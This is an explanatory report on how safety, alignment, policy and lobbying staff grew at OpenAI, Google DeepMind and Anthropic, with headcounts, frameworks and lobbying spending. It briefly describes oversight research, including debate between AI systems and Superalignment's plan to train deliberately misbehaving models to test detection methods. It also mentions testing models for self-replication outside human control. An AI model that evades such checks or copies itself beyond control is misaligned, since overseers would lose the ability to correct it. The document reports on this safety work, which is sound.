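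Hilton's figures exclude most product safety staff. He named two product safety teams, Applied Safety and Trust and Safety, but did not give their sizes. He also mentioned a Governance team within policy research that advised OpenAI's leaders on avoiding existential risk.

Hilton wrote the post as an OpenAI employee, which affects how far to trust it, and Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft. In March 2026 Hilton added a warning that many of the claims no longer held and that OpenAI's leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements. He did not single out the headcounts, which were a colleague's round numbers that many people at the company could have checked. His remarks about what the leaders cared about deserve more doubt than the headcounts.

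### When each group began

The table gives the earliest date with evidence that each group existed. A group whose entry begins with "by" may have started earlier.

| Group | Earliest date | First known leader | Size on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind AI safety group | By 2016 | Not known | At least 3 in 2016 |
| DeepMind Ethics & Society | October 2017 | Verity Harding and Sean Legassick | 8, with a target of 25 in a year |
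| DeepMind Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams | By May 2022 | Not known | Not known |
| OpenAI safety research | Between August 2016 and November 2017 | Dario Amodei | At least 2 in July 2017 |
| OpenAI policy | First known member joined by August 2016 | Jack Clark | About 15 policy researchers in August 2022 |
| OpenAI interpretability | By 2020 | Chris Olah | Not known |
| OpenAI Reflection team, later Alignment | By 2020 | Paul Christiano, then Jan Leike from 2021 | 7 at the end of 2020 |
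| OpenAI Applied Safety, and Trust and Safety | By August 2022 | Not known | Not known |
| Anthropic interpretability | By May 2022 | Chris Olah | Not known |
| Anthropic policy | 2021 | Jack Clark | Not known |

Anthropic's first teams are hard to date because the evidence is more about people than departments. DeepMind's alignment researchers wrote in May 2022 that they were developing interpretability tools similar to Anthropic's, so Olah's research had continued at the new company and already had some influence. Clark took charge of policy. One reader of Hilton's post had heard that Kaplan led an alignment team at Anthropic but was unsure, so the table leaves it out.

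### DeepMind's hiring round of May 2022

The evidence for growth varies in strength. A founding date shows only that a team existed, and a job advertisement shows that managers had permission to hire. A stated number of posts or a target size shows how much growth they expected, and only this kind of evidence could be used to calculate a baseline.

In May 2022 DeepMind advertised jobs on two teams within its technical AGI safety group. The Alignment team looked for ways to prevent an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes, and ran many small projects at once. The Scalable Alignment team tried to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models. One of its ideas was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them, so each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

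The advertisement covered six kinds of job. The Alignment team wanted research scientists and research engineers. The Scalable Alignment team wanted research scientists in machine learning, research scientists in cognitive science, research engineers and software engineers. DeepMind did not give the number of posts, the current size of either team or a target.

In its 2022 round, DeepMind planned to consider applications on a rolling basis until it had filled the posts, and it probably would not run another round that year. This suggests a limited number of openings and occasional recruitment, though managers could have approved a new round in 2023 without any change in public mood. Applicants could also ask to start up to a year later. Someone hired in the 2022 round might therefore have arrived in the spring of 2023, just as the pause letter appeared, and anyone counting staff that summer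 would have included them in the surge even though they were hired under the old plan.

Location also limited recruitment. Both teams were in London, and DeepMind allowed partly but not fully remote work. One reader guessed that 90 percent of the interested people outside London would not move there. Shah, the DeepMind alignment researcher, agreed that the company lost talent this way, but he valued working in person and noted that the policy was company-wide. Another reader, halfway through a six-month grant to move into AI safety, asked whether to wait three months before applying. Shah eventually advised applying at once and asking for a later interview, because the posts might be gone if the reader waited.

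The advertisement is also evidence against attributing the growth of safety teams simply to the attention that followed ChatGPT. In 2022 DeepMind's safety researchers had already run an alignment workshop that drew more than 100 people, and they worked closely with the teams that trained its large language models. Ethics & Society still existed, as did a separate Strategy and Governance team. Shah found his colleagues more receptive to arguments about risk in 2023, but this built on existing interest.

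### Anthropic's money and hiring in 2022

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021 and $580 million in April 2022. It had little revenue before 2024, so investors' money paid for its early staff. The sums were enough to hire many people beyond the seven founders. The founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, so some of the money was very likely for safety research.

But a funding round shows only that a company could hire, not whom it meant to hire. The same money has to cover both salaries and the large amount of computing power needed to train large models. There is no public target for Anthropic's safety staff in 2022, so its plans have to be inferred from its purpose and budget. Of the three companies, Anthropic gives the most reason to expect that its safety staff would have grown without the 2023 surge, but it also has the least reliable figures for estimating that growth.

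### OpenAI's alignment plan of August 2022

Hilton's post and OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), both from the same week in August 2022, show what OpenAI intended three months before ChatGPT. Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote the second as a public statement of the company's plan.

OpenAI planned to train models with human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves. It reported progress on the first two. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a model trained with human feedback, to those of a model 100 times larger without such training. The extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power used for GPT-3's initial training, and about 20,000 hours of human work. In another experiment, people found 50 percent more flaws in summaries when a model wrote critical comments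 to help them.

Alignment research also met a commercial need before ChatGPT. OpenAI's paying customers already preferred InstructGPT on average, and the company found their requests useful for its alignment research. A cheap method that improved the product would have attracted investment in any case.

OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability and in robustness, which means making models behave reliably in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. It invited people with those skills to apply for research scientist posts and closed with a general call for research engineers and research scientists, but it gave no number of posts or hiring target. OpenAI had employed a leading interpretability group until the split at the end of 2020, so hiring interpretability researchers in 2022 would have rebuilt a lost team as much as it expanded the company's safety work.

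Hilton gives the clearest statement that OpenAI intended to expand its safety work. In several company meetings shortly before his post, OpenAI's leaders had stressed the need to scale up this work over time, and they had encouraged employees to learn about alignment. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had recently begun to spend half of his time on safety. Hilton also expected the leaders to welcome any researcher talented enough to start a new alignment project. If he was right, the team was limited more by a shortage of suitable people than by a lack of money, and the wider pool of recruits after 2023 could have allowed OpenAI to carry out its existing plans.

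The intention is credible but vague, since "scale up over time" could describe a team growing from 30 to 40 people in two years or one growing from 30 to 200. The research plan also did not require a large human staff, because its long-term aim was for AI systems to do almost all of the intellectual work of alignment research while people mainly reviewed the results.

OpenAI kept the idea in 2023, when it announced that its Superalignment team would build an AI system able to do alignment research at about the level of a person. The team's research agenda was therefore at least ten months old when OpenAI announced it, but the resources were new. Leike told Wiblin in 2023 that the computing power OpenAI had promised was much more than three times what it had previously been investing in alignment, and nothing in the 2022 plan suggests an increase on that scale.

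## 2023: new alignment and preparedness teams

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all added safety staff in 2023. OpenAI announced two new teams, Google DeepMind enlarged an existing team, and Anthropic more than tripled its total workforce. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, whose team leaders publicly discussed their teams' size and purpose, and weakest for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

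OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement. The team would work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which the company thought could arrive within the decade. OpenAI did not expect training on human ratings to work for such systems. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems in four years. Sutskever and Leike co-led the team, and Sutskever made it his main research focus.

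The plan had three stages. Researchers would first look for a way to train a model on tasks too hard for people to check, partly by using other AI systems as checkers. They would then search the trained model for bad behavior and for signs of problems in its internals. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to misbehave and test whether their methods caught it. OpenAI described this work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of ChatGPT. Some coverage blurred the distinction, including AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), which listed the safety of current models among the new team's tasks.

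OpenAI also promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date, for use over the four years. Leike told Wiblin that "secured" meant everything the company could already use and everything it had on order. The computing power was for work on the problem, whichever team did it, so another group that was good at running large experiments might use much of it. When Wiblin relayed a skeptical listener's question about whether spending on capabilities was rising even faster, Leike replied that the right comparison was with earlier spending on alignment. But a fixed amount becomes a smaller proportion as a company buys more computers. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work later told Fortune (2024) that the team never received the promised computing power.

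Leike told Filan in July 2023 that the team had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it unlikely to pass 100 within the four years, because he expected AI systems to do most of the work by then.

Most of the 20 probably worked at OpenAI already. The company announced that researchers and engineers from its previous alignment team were joining, along with researchers from other teams. Leike tweeted that most of the previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire. Neither gave a number, but OpenAI named eight people who were joining besides the alignment team's members. If all eight were among Leike's 20, about 12 came from the old team. Some of the eight may have been recent hires.

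Twelve is far fewer than the 30 or so alignment researchers whom Hilton estimated at OpenAI in August 2022, but that doesn't mean the others left. Leike told Filan that the alignment team of 2022 had two parts. Practical alignment worked on OpenAI's most capable current models and spent much of its time on GPT-4. Scalable alignment worked on problems that would appear only with stronger models, and it became Superalignment. After ChatGPT's success, practical alignment spread to many other teams and became a project of "probably more than a hundred people or even hundreds."

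Leike gave Wiblin a similar figure. He said OpenAI probably had more than 100 alignment staff, counting everyone who worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, compared with three to five people doing that work two years earlier. This increase of at least twentyfold is by far the largest on record at any of the three companies in this period. Leike attributed it to ChatGPT having become a big product, with a lot of work going into improving its training and making it pleasant to use.

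The safety share of OpenAI's staff depends heavily on whether those 100 people count as safety staff. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 late in the year, according to The Information. In July the Superalignment team's 20 people were therefore between 3 and 5 percent of the company, and the wider group of 100 was between 13 and 27 percent. Leike didn't claim that the wider group was preparing for superintelligence. Many of its members were probably product developers whose work also made the product safer.

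Leike forecast that the smaller team would grow from 20 people to 30 in six months, an increase of half. OpenAI's total staff roughly doubled in about ten months, which is a similar rate. Even if the team had hired everyone Leike hoped for, its share of the company would have stayed about the same.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI announced its other new team, Preparedness, in October 2023, shortly before the summit at Bletchley Park. Its job was to assess how dangerous the company's newest models were and how dangerous the next ones might be. The team began with four risks: persuasion aimed at individuals; cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that could copy themselves and operate without human control.

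Aleksander Madry (also spelled Mądry), a professor on leave from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Preparedness team. In a talk that December, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023) placed the company's three safety teams on a spectrum. Safety Systems, at one end, tried to stop people from exploiting OpenAI's current products, while Superalignment, at the other, worried about AI systems that would themselves do harm. Preparedness, in between, dealt chiefly with how much damage malicious people could do with AI as it improved.

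Preparedness started with very few people. When OpenAI announced the team, an employee who posted online as leopold named two early members. Madry named one of them and a third person in his December talk, so the team had at least four members, including him. According to DIGIT, OpenAI initially advertised two kinds of job, national security threat researcher and research engineer. It also recruited through a competition that asked the public for unusual but plausible ways to misuse its models. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for its services and planned to look for job candidates among the best entrants. The competition received hundreds of entries.

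The Preparedness team gives the attention explanation its best support. The announcement linked the team to the voluntary commitments OpenAI had made in July and to the British summit. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (Mądry, 2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, presented the company's work on catastrophic risk as another way to meet those commitments. In a submission to the British government, OpenAI (2023) described both of its new teams, Superalignment and Preparedness, as investments in safety breakthroughs, but did not mention that Superalignment drew heavily on staff from an older team.

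Some of this work had nonetheless begun before governments asked for it. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could replicate itself. Leike mentioned in July that OpenAI's governance team was working on how to evaluate models' dangerous capabilities. DIGIT, citing Madry's LinkedIn profile, reported that he had been a full-time employee for about six months when OpenAI announced his team. So OpenAI hired him in about April, before the Senate hearing and the White House commitments. Governments may still have sped up the team's creation and clarified its purpose.

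Readers of leopold's post disagreed about the value of such a team. One asked whether OpenAI's senior managers would really stop developing AGI if the team concluded they should, and suspected the money was part of the company's public relations budget. Another thought paying people to study the effects of the technology was good in itself, and that no company could solve the problem alone because its competitors would carry on. If the first reader was right, public pressure could add safety jobs without making the company more careful.

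### Google DeepMind after the merger

Google DeepMind did not announce a comparable new team in 2023, but its existing one grew quickly. In August 2024, the leaders of its AGI Safety & Alignment team reported that the team had grown 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled since the end of 2022. These are the only growth rates that insiders at any of the three companies have given for a whole safety team over this period.

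When a reader asked how large the team now was, Shah said any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on how one drew its boundaries. The growth rates were based on one specific but arbitrary boundary, though he expected others to give similar rates. His count excluded people who worked on present-day safety or on making models resist attacks.

If the team had 30 to 50 members in August 2024, its 37 percent growth that year amounted to only 8 to 14 people. The figures also don't separate new hires from employees who transferred from elsewhere in Google. Some of the 39 percent growth in 2023 may therefore have come from the merger with Google Brain that April, which brought more machine-learning researchers into the same organization.

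By August 2024 the team had two parts. AGI Alignment worked on interpretability and on ways of supervising systems more capable than people. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and helped Google prepare for them. Both belonged to a larger safety organization under Anca Dragan, which also included Gemini Safety, the group responsible for safety training of the current Gemini models. When a reader asked why the published research included so little work on practical defenses, Shah's team replied that other teams at Google DeepMind did a lot of it but seldom published, because the work was mostly applying known techniques. So Google DeepMind's product safety staff could have grown much faster than its AGI safety staff without outsiders noticing.

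No explanation fits the timing of the growth perfectly. Growth of 37 percent in less than eight months is an annual rate of about 60 percent, well above the 39 percent of 2023. If public alarm had caused the growth, the increase should have been largest in 2023 or soon after. Part of the acceleration could be due to the delay between when a company decides to hire and when new employees arrive, but demand from Google's products also rose as the company added Gemini to them.

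The leaders also described frontier safety as one of the team's three main research bets over the previous year and a half. By that account, the work began in early 2023, around the time of the pause letter, but "a year and a half" is too approximate to show which came first.

### Anthropic more than triples its staff

Anthropic grew much faster than OpenAI in 2023. The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees at the start of the year to 300 near the end.

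| Company | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Growth | Total money raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 85 | 300 | 3.5 times | More than $7 billion |
| Synthesia | 139 | 300 | 2.2 times | $156 million |
| OpenAI | 375 | 770 | 2.1 times | $11 billion |
| Cohere | 150 | 275 | 1.8 times | $435 million |

Even Synthesia and Cohere, which were not central to the debate about extinction, roughly doubled in size. A safety team at a fast-growing AI company could therefore have doubled in 2023 by keeping its share of the staff, even if its managers' concern about risk had not changed.

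Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, or about $137,000 for each of its 300 employees before computing costs. That could not have covered the hiring, so investors paid for it. Anthropic had raised $704 million by April 2022 and more than $7 billion in total by late 2023. The new money could have paid for long-planned research or for staff hired ahead of sales.

The Information's totals do not show how many of the 300 worked on interpretability, alignment or other kinds of safety. Anthropic's total staff grew 3.5 times, but the share working on safety probably fell, which would mean that safety staff grew by less.

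The best evidence on safety hiring comes from *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), in which he named four groups at Anthropic that "have had to greatly ramp up hiring": security, trust and safety, red teaming, and interpretability. He said all four had to be ready to meet the requirements of a new company policy. He gave no numbers, and he was speaking to governments that wanted to hear about such hiring. The list is still informative because it includes interpretability, which no customer was asking for, as well as trust and safety, which a company with a chatbot needs anyway.

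### The safety frameworks and the work they created

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of three similar documents. Each describes the dangerous abilities a company will look for in its models and the safeguards it must have in place if it finds them. The first version of Anthropic's policy took effect on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). It covered catastrophic risks, defined as damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

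Anthropic sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the safety levels of biological laboratories. Its models in 2023 were at level 2, meaning they posed a wide range of ordinary risks but could not yet contribute to catastrophe. A model would reach level 3 when it became useful in practice for catastrophic misuse of biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear material. Anthropic could release a level 3 model only if terrorists and other non-state attackers could not steal it and experts failed to extract dangerous information from it. The company promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet a level's requirements.

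A framework like this creates permanent work because the testing never ends. Amodei argued that general progress is predictable but nobody can predict when a model will acquire a particular skill, so Anthropic had to test at regular intervals as it used more computing power for training. It also had to build defenses before any model needed them. Amodei recommended that companies write these requirements into their research and product plans, so that a missed safety deadline would delay the next model. Managers who want to release products on time then have their own reason to approve safety jobs.

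Anthropic divided the work among several groups. It later reported that its Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science teams had focused on threat modeling, or working out how someone might use a model to cause a disaster, and had consulted outside experts about it. The officer responsible for the company's compliance reported to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of outsiders that helps oversee the company. Anthropic gave this role to one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, and later to another, Jared Kaplan, rather than hiring someone new. When it updated the policy in October 2024, it advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the daily work.

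OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on December 18, 2023. Under the framework, the Preparedness team does research, testing and forecasting, and reports regularly to a Safety Advisory Group. Madry said that internal reports were already going to the group and to the company's leaders every month. The group's members came from the product, research and safety teams, so it added duties for existing employees instead of creating new jobs. Madry also planned safety drills in which staff would practice responding to an urgent danger.

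Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework followed in 2024. The Frontier Safety team led the work for all of Google. This was more complicated than at OpenAI or Anthropic because Google uses its models in many products. The team tests for critical capability levels, the points at which a model's abilities would call for stronger safeguards, and was still working out which safeguards each level required. Critics noted that the framework contained no firm commitments. The team's leaders acknowledged this, explaining that the science was at an early stage, and pointed out that they had run and reported dangerous capability tests for Gemini 1.5.

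| Company | Framework | First version | Recurring work | Main teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Tests at intervals during the development of larger models; safeguards for the next safety level | Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science, security, trust and safety, interpretability |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Tests, forecasts and monthly internal reports on four kinds of risk | Preparedness |
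| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 2024 | Dangerous capability tests and published results for new models | Frontier Safety |

Google DeepMind's team had already grown and tested several models before it published a framework. OpenAI formed its team first, and the team then wrote the framework. Anthropic is the only one of the three where a company leader said that the policy itself had forced teams to hire. The amount of work at Anthropic also kept growing. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains rules for regular Risk Reports and for the outside experts who review them, and people have to write the reports and deal with the reviewers.

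When Anthropic introduced its policy, it credited ARC Evals, the testing group within the Alignment Research Center, with originating the approach. The idea for the frameworks did not come from governments or customers. Amodei told the summit that he had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, and that a co-founder had spent half of theirs. The drafting must have started by about mid-June 2023, at least a month before the White House announced its commitments. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it published its policy partly because it wanted all leading developers to adopt such policies.

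The frameworks then spread partly because companies imitated each other. Amodei hoped for a "race to the top" in which companies would borrow from each other. Leopold described OpenAI's planned policy as its version of Anthropic's, and the leaders of Google DeepMind's team wrote that their framework took a similar approach to both. Government attention probably helped too, since the British government asked companies to publish safety policies before the summit. The frameworks are the clearest case in 2023 of outside pressure, from a nonprofit, competitors and governments, leading to permanent safety jobs.

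### The reasons insiders gave for hiring

Leike gave several reasons for OpenAI's investment in alignment, only some of which involved the public. He told Filan that training on human feedback had made models much more valuable commercially, which made it more attractive for companies to fund research that produces such techniques. He told Wiblin that "Nobody forced them to" promise the computing power. That is consistent with the dates, since OpenAI announced the promise 16 days before the White House published its commitments, but OpenAI may still have wanted to look responsible after months of public criticism.

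Leike thought public attention helped bring people in. He was happy with how far ChatGPT had moved the conversation about AI risk and alignment research, and he said that people who called the problem unsolvable were "indirectly doing recruiting for us" because they drew attention to it. OpenAI wanted skilled machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment, and public alarm was one of the few things that might make them consider changing fields. In 2023, public attention may have increased the supply of recruits more than the companies' demand for them.

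In 2023, Shah said that colleagues at Google DeepMind had become more receptive to arguments about risk because the prospect of building AGI now felt "a lot more visceral" to them. He said this after the pause letter, while governments were meeting companies to discuss extinction, but he didn't attribute the change to the letter or to the press, so his remark supports the attention explanation less than its timing suggests. Colleagues who already worried about extinction felt more urgency because the acceleration they had expected was now happening. A third group was puzzled that anyone was surprised, since the systems of a year or two earlier had made the progress predictable.

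All three reactions were responses to what the models could do. Shah saw interest in work on fairness, privacy and disinformation growing just as it was in alignment. He treated public opinion separately, as a possible source of support for regulation and of new recruits. He also warned that DeepMind was too large for him to know well how its mood had changed.

Shah's account only partly separates the models from the public debate, because the release of ChatGPT started that debate. Even so, an employee who became worried after using a model would have done so without the open letters and hearings. If Shah was right about his colleagues, part of the increased support for safety work inside Google DeepMind would have come anyway, once the models were good enough.

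The insiders who credited governments did so when addressing governments. In a written statement to senators, Madry linked OpenAI's work on catastrophic risk to the July commitments. Three days later, in a talk to AI safety researchers, he described Preparedness as a response to increasingly capable systems that people were connecting to everything else, and did not mention the commitments. Both accounts can be true, but a company has a reason to tell legislators that its voluntary promises are producing results.

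## 2023 to 2026: policy staff and lobbyists

OpenAI's global affairs team, which represents the company to governments, grew from three people at the start of 2023 to 35 in June 2024. The company gave these figures to the Financial Times and said it planned to reach 50 by the end of 2024, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation* (2024). This is the clearest increase on record at any of the three companies, because both figures came from the company and cover one named team. Leike's group of more than 100 alignment staff had grown by a larger multiple, but it had no fixed boundary.

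OpenAI's global affairs team grew almost twelvefold in about 17 months, reaching 35 people in June 2024. The company as a whole grew a little more than threefold, from 375 employees in February 2023 to roughly 1,200 in mid-2024, so the team's share of the staff rose from 0.8 percent to about 2.9 percent. The team was also larger than Leike had expected the Superalignment team to be at the end of 2023.

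The multiple is large partly because OpenAI started with so few policy staff. David Robinson, OpenAI's head of policy planning, said that the company had three people working on public policy when ChatGPT had 100 million users. The target of 50 was a plan, and the evidence of OpenAI's later policy growth comes mainly from individual hires and lobbying disclosures.

### Policy research and representation

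OpenAI's global affairs staff, who deal with governments, grew far more than its policy research staff. Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 15 policy researchers in August 2022, five times the number of people who dealt with governments a few months later. By June 2024, global affairs staff probably outnumbered the researchers. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised it on preparing for more powerful AI, in 2024, and the outside count of the field in September 2025 gave the company only 10 full-time equivalents for governance work. That count and Hilton's estimate used different methods, so they don't show that policy research shrank. But research would have had to grow to about 175 people to match the growth rate of global affairs, and nothing suggests that it did.

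Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that OpenAI was replacing AI policy specialists with generic technology lobbyists. The backgrounds of its recruits partly support this. Chan Park, its first in-house lobbyist, came from Microsoft. Chris Lehane, who joined in April 2024 and became its top lobbyist, had worked for the Clinton administration and Airbnb. But a company can hire lobbyists for their knowledge of legislatures without dismissing researchers.

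The evidence for Anthropic consists mostly of the names of individual staff. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had hired Mary Croghan, a lobbyist who had worked for Republicans, and several former Biden administration officials, including Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra. The article also named Benjamin Merkel, then a legislative analyst at Anthropic, who first appeared as a registered lobbyist in the company's disclosure for early 2026. The number of registered lobbyists therefore understates the number of policy staff, and a new name on the list can be an existing employee with new duties.

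### The first lobbyists

US law requires companies and lobbying firms to report every quarter who lobbied the federal government, on which issues, and about how much it cost. These reports are the best continuous evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic because they are official and use the same form each time. They exclude lobbying of state and foreign governments, which is a large part of what OpenAI's global affairs team does.

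Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had federal lobbyists in mid-2022 (Issue One, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026). Anthropic was the first of the two to hire them, engaging two outside firms in January 2023, two months before the pause letter (Oprysko, *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*, 2024). Federal policymakers were then just beginning to consider regulating AI, and Anthropic had almost no sales to protect. Its first in-house lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, a former Senate and Justice Department lawyer, joined in the fall of 2023 and registered on March 19, 2024 (Anthropic, *Lobbying Registration*, 2024).

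OpenAI at first relied on Altman, who visited legislators and testified. The law firm DLA Piper helped him prepare for his Senate hearing in May 2023, but it registered to lobby for OpenAI only from October 2, according to *OpenAI registers to lobby* (2023). Park also joined that October. Bloomberg Law found no earlier lobbying of Congress by OpenAI in federal disclosures, and reported that the company had hired a second large firm, Akin Gump, by December. OpenAI hired lobbyists after legislators had begun asking it questions, which fits the attention explanation reasonably well.

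The in-house lobbying teams remained small. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists four lobbyists for the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic (2026) named seven for the first quarter of 2026, three of them new. These are far fewer than the 35 people in global affairs in 2024, partly because they include only people who did federal lobbying.

### Spending on federal lobbying

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
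|---|---|---|
| 2022 | None | None |
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000, all to outside firms |
| 2024 | $1.75 million | About $0.8 million |
| 2025 | About $3.0 million | $3.1 million |
| January to September 2026 | $3.75 million | $5.64 million |

OpenAI's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Fortune (2025). Its 2025 figure is the three-year total of $5.01 million from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, minus the figures for 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's 2023 figure comes from Oprysko, although the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026) puts its first-year spending at $210,000. Its 2025 figure of $3.1 million comes from Quartz (2026). The 2024 estimate is the least certain. It is the $3.92 million that Legis1 counted for Anthropic's in-house lobbying since March 2024, minus the $3.1 million for 2025, and it assumes that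 Legis1 counted to the end of 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 than in all of 2025. The 2026 figures combine first-half totals from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) with third-quarter spending from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which reports $1.53 million for OpenAI and $2.11 million for Anthropic.

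OpenAI spent an average of about $440,000 a quarter on lobbying in 2024, roughly 70 percent more than the $260,000 it spent in its first quarter of lobbying, at the end of 2023. The best-known comparison, Fortune's description of OpenAI's 2024 spending as nearly seven times that of 2023, is misleading because OpenAI registered only in October 2023, so the 2023 figure covers a single quarter. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) confirms this by describing the $340,000 spent in the next quarter as a 30 percent increase.

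Other published totals are higher. The Center for AI Policy, which favors stricter rules, gives $380,000 for OpenAI in 2023 because it includes payments to outside lobbying firms. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods, but POGO may also have added the outside firms' reports. Companies are supposed to include payments to those firms in their own reports, so adding both sets of reports can count the same money twice.

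Lobbying spending grew fastest well after the 2023 surge. OpenAI's quarterly spending roughly doubled between late 2023 and early 2025, when it reached $560,000, and then almost tripled by the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's rose nearly sixfold over the same year and a half, from $360,000 to $2.11 million. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) gives the early 2025 figures.

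The trend in AI lobbying by all organizations was different. For each year, Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted the federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once.

| Year | Lobbyists working on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number was flat from 2020 to 2022, jumped 66 percent in 2023, and grew only 15 percent in 2025, as would be expected from a response to sudden public attention. OpenAI and Anthropic joined the increase in 2023, but their spending kept rising after the wider growth slowed, so their later growth needs an explanation specific to AI developers.

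### Google DeepMind inside Google

Google DeepMind is hard to compare because Google lobbies on its behalf. Google reported $3 million of federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2023, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), and $2.9 million in the first quarter of 2026. Spending rose to $3.57 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). For that quarter, Issue One gives $5.3 million and 111 lobbyists for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both totals cover search, advertising and video as well as AI, and they do not show how much of the spending concerned DeepMind.

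Google may have responded to the alarm about AI even though its lobbying spending stayed nearly flat through early 2026. A company with a large lobbying operation can move existing lobbyists onto a new subject, while OpenAI and Anthropic had none to move. Many companies seem to have reassigned lobbyists in this way, because Public Citizen's count of lobbyists working on AI grew 168 percent between 2022 and 2025, while the total number of federal lobbyists grew 8 percent.

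DeepMind's early policy units and the 10 full-time equivalents in the outside count of 2025 are not enough to establish how fast its own policy research staff grew. If DeepMind's policy staff grew less than OpenAI's, a likely reason is that Google already employed people to talk to governments.

### What the hires were for

European regulation was an early reason for hiring. By June 2024 OpenAI had global affairs staff in Belgium, Ireland, France, India, Singapore, Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States. The company had also taken part in discussions on the European Union's AI Act. It argued that some of its models should not count as "high risk," a category with stricter duties. It also opposed giving regulators access to pre-training data, the text a model first learns from, and said the data later used to adapt a model for specific tasks was a better guide to risk. The EU still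 brought OpenAI's most advanced models under the law and gave regulators access to training data for high-risk systems in specific cases.

Foreign markets were another reason to hire policy staff. Bloomberg Law reported in April 2024 that OpenAI was expanding its lobbying, policy and messaging teams to shape government rules and to win customers for its tools, at home and abroad. A single meeting with a foreign ministry could serve both purposes.

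State legislation later became more important, and OpenAI announced three hires for state policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official who had led Amazon's public policy work in New York, took charge of policy and partnerships in the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta, took on the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, who had worked for several security companies, took on state cyber defense policy.

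These hires served a strategy that Lehane calls "reverse federalism," in which large states adopt similar rules and so create a national standard without Congress. OpenAI had already influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York, according to Axios. In 2025 Anthropic urged members of Congress to vote against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, according to two people who spoke to Albergotti.

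Governments are also customers. Tony Samp, a DLA Piper lobbyist who works for OpenAI, called the US government "a gigantic potential customer" that also lends credibility to new technology, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the company offered its products to all three branches of the federal government for $1.

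Anthropic's lobbying filings covered many more subjects by 2026. When it registered Appleton in March 2024, it described its lobbying only as "Artificial intelligence policy". In its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter of 2026, it listed 25 subjects under the computer industry alone, including export controls, military procurement, health care, energy for data centers, child safety and the effect of AI on jobs. According to Axios, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that June, its models went offline, and the company scrambled to negotiate. A company in that position needs people in Washington regardless of public opinion about extinction.

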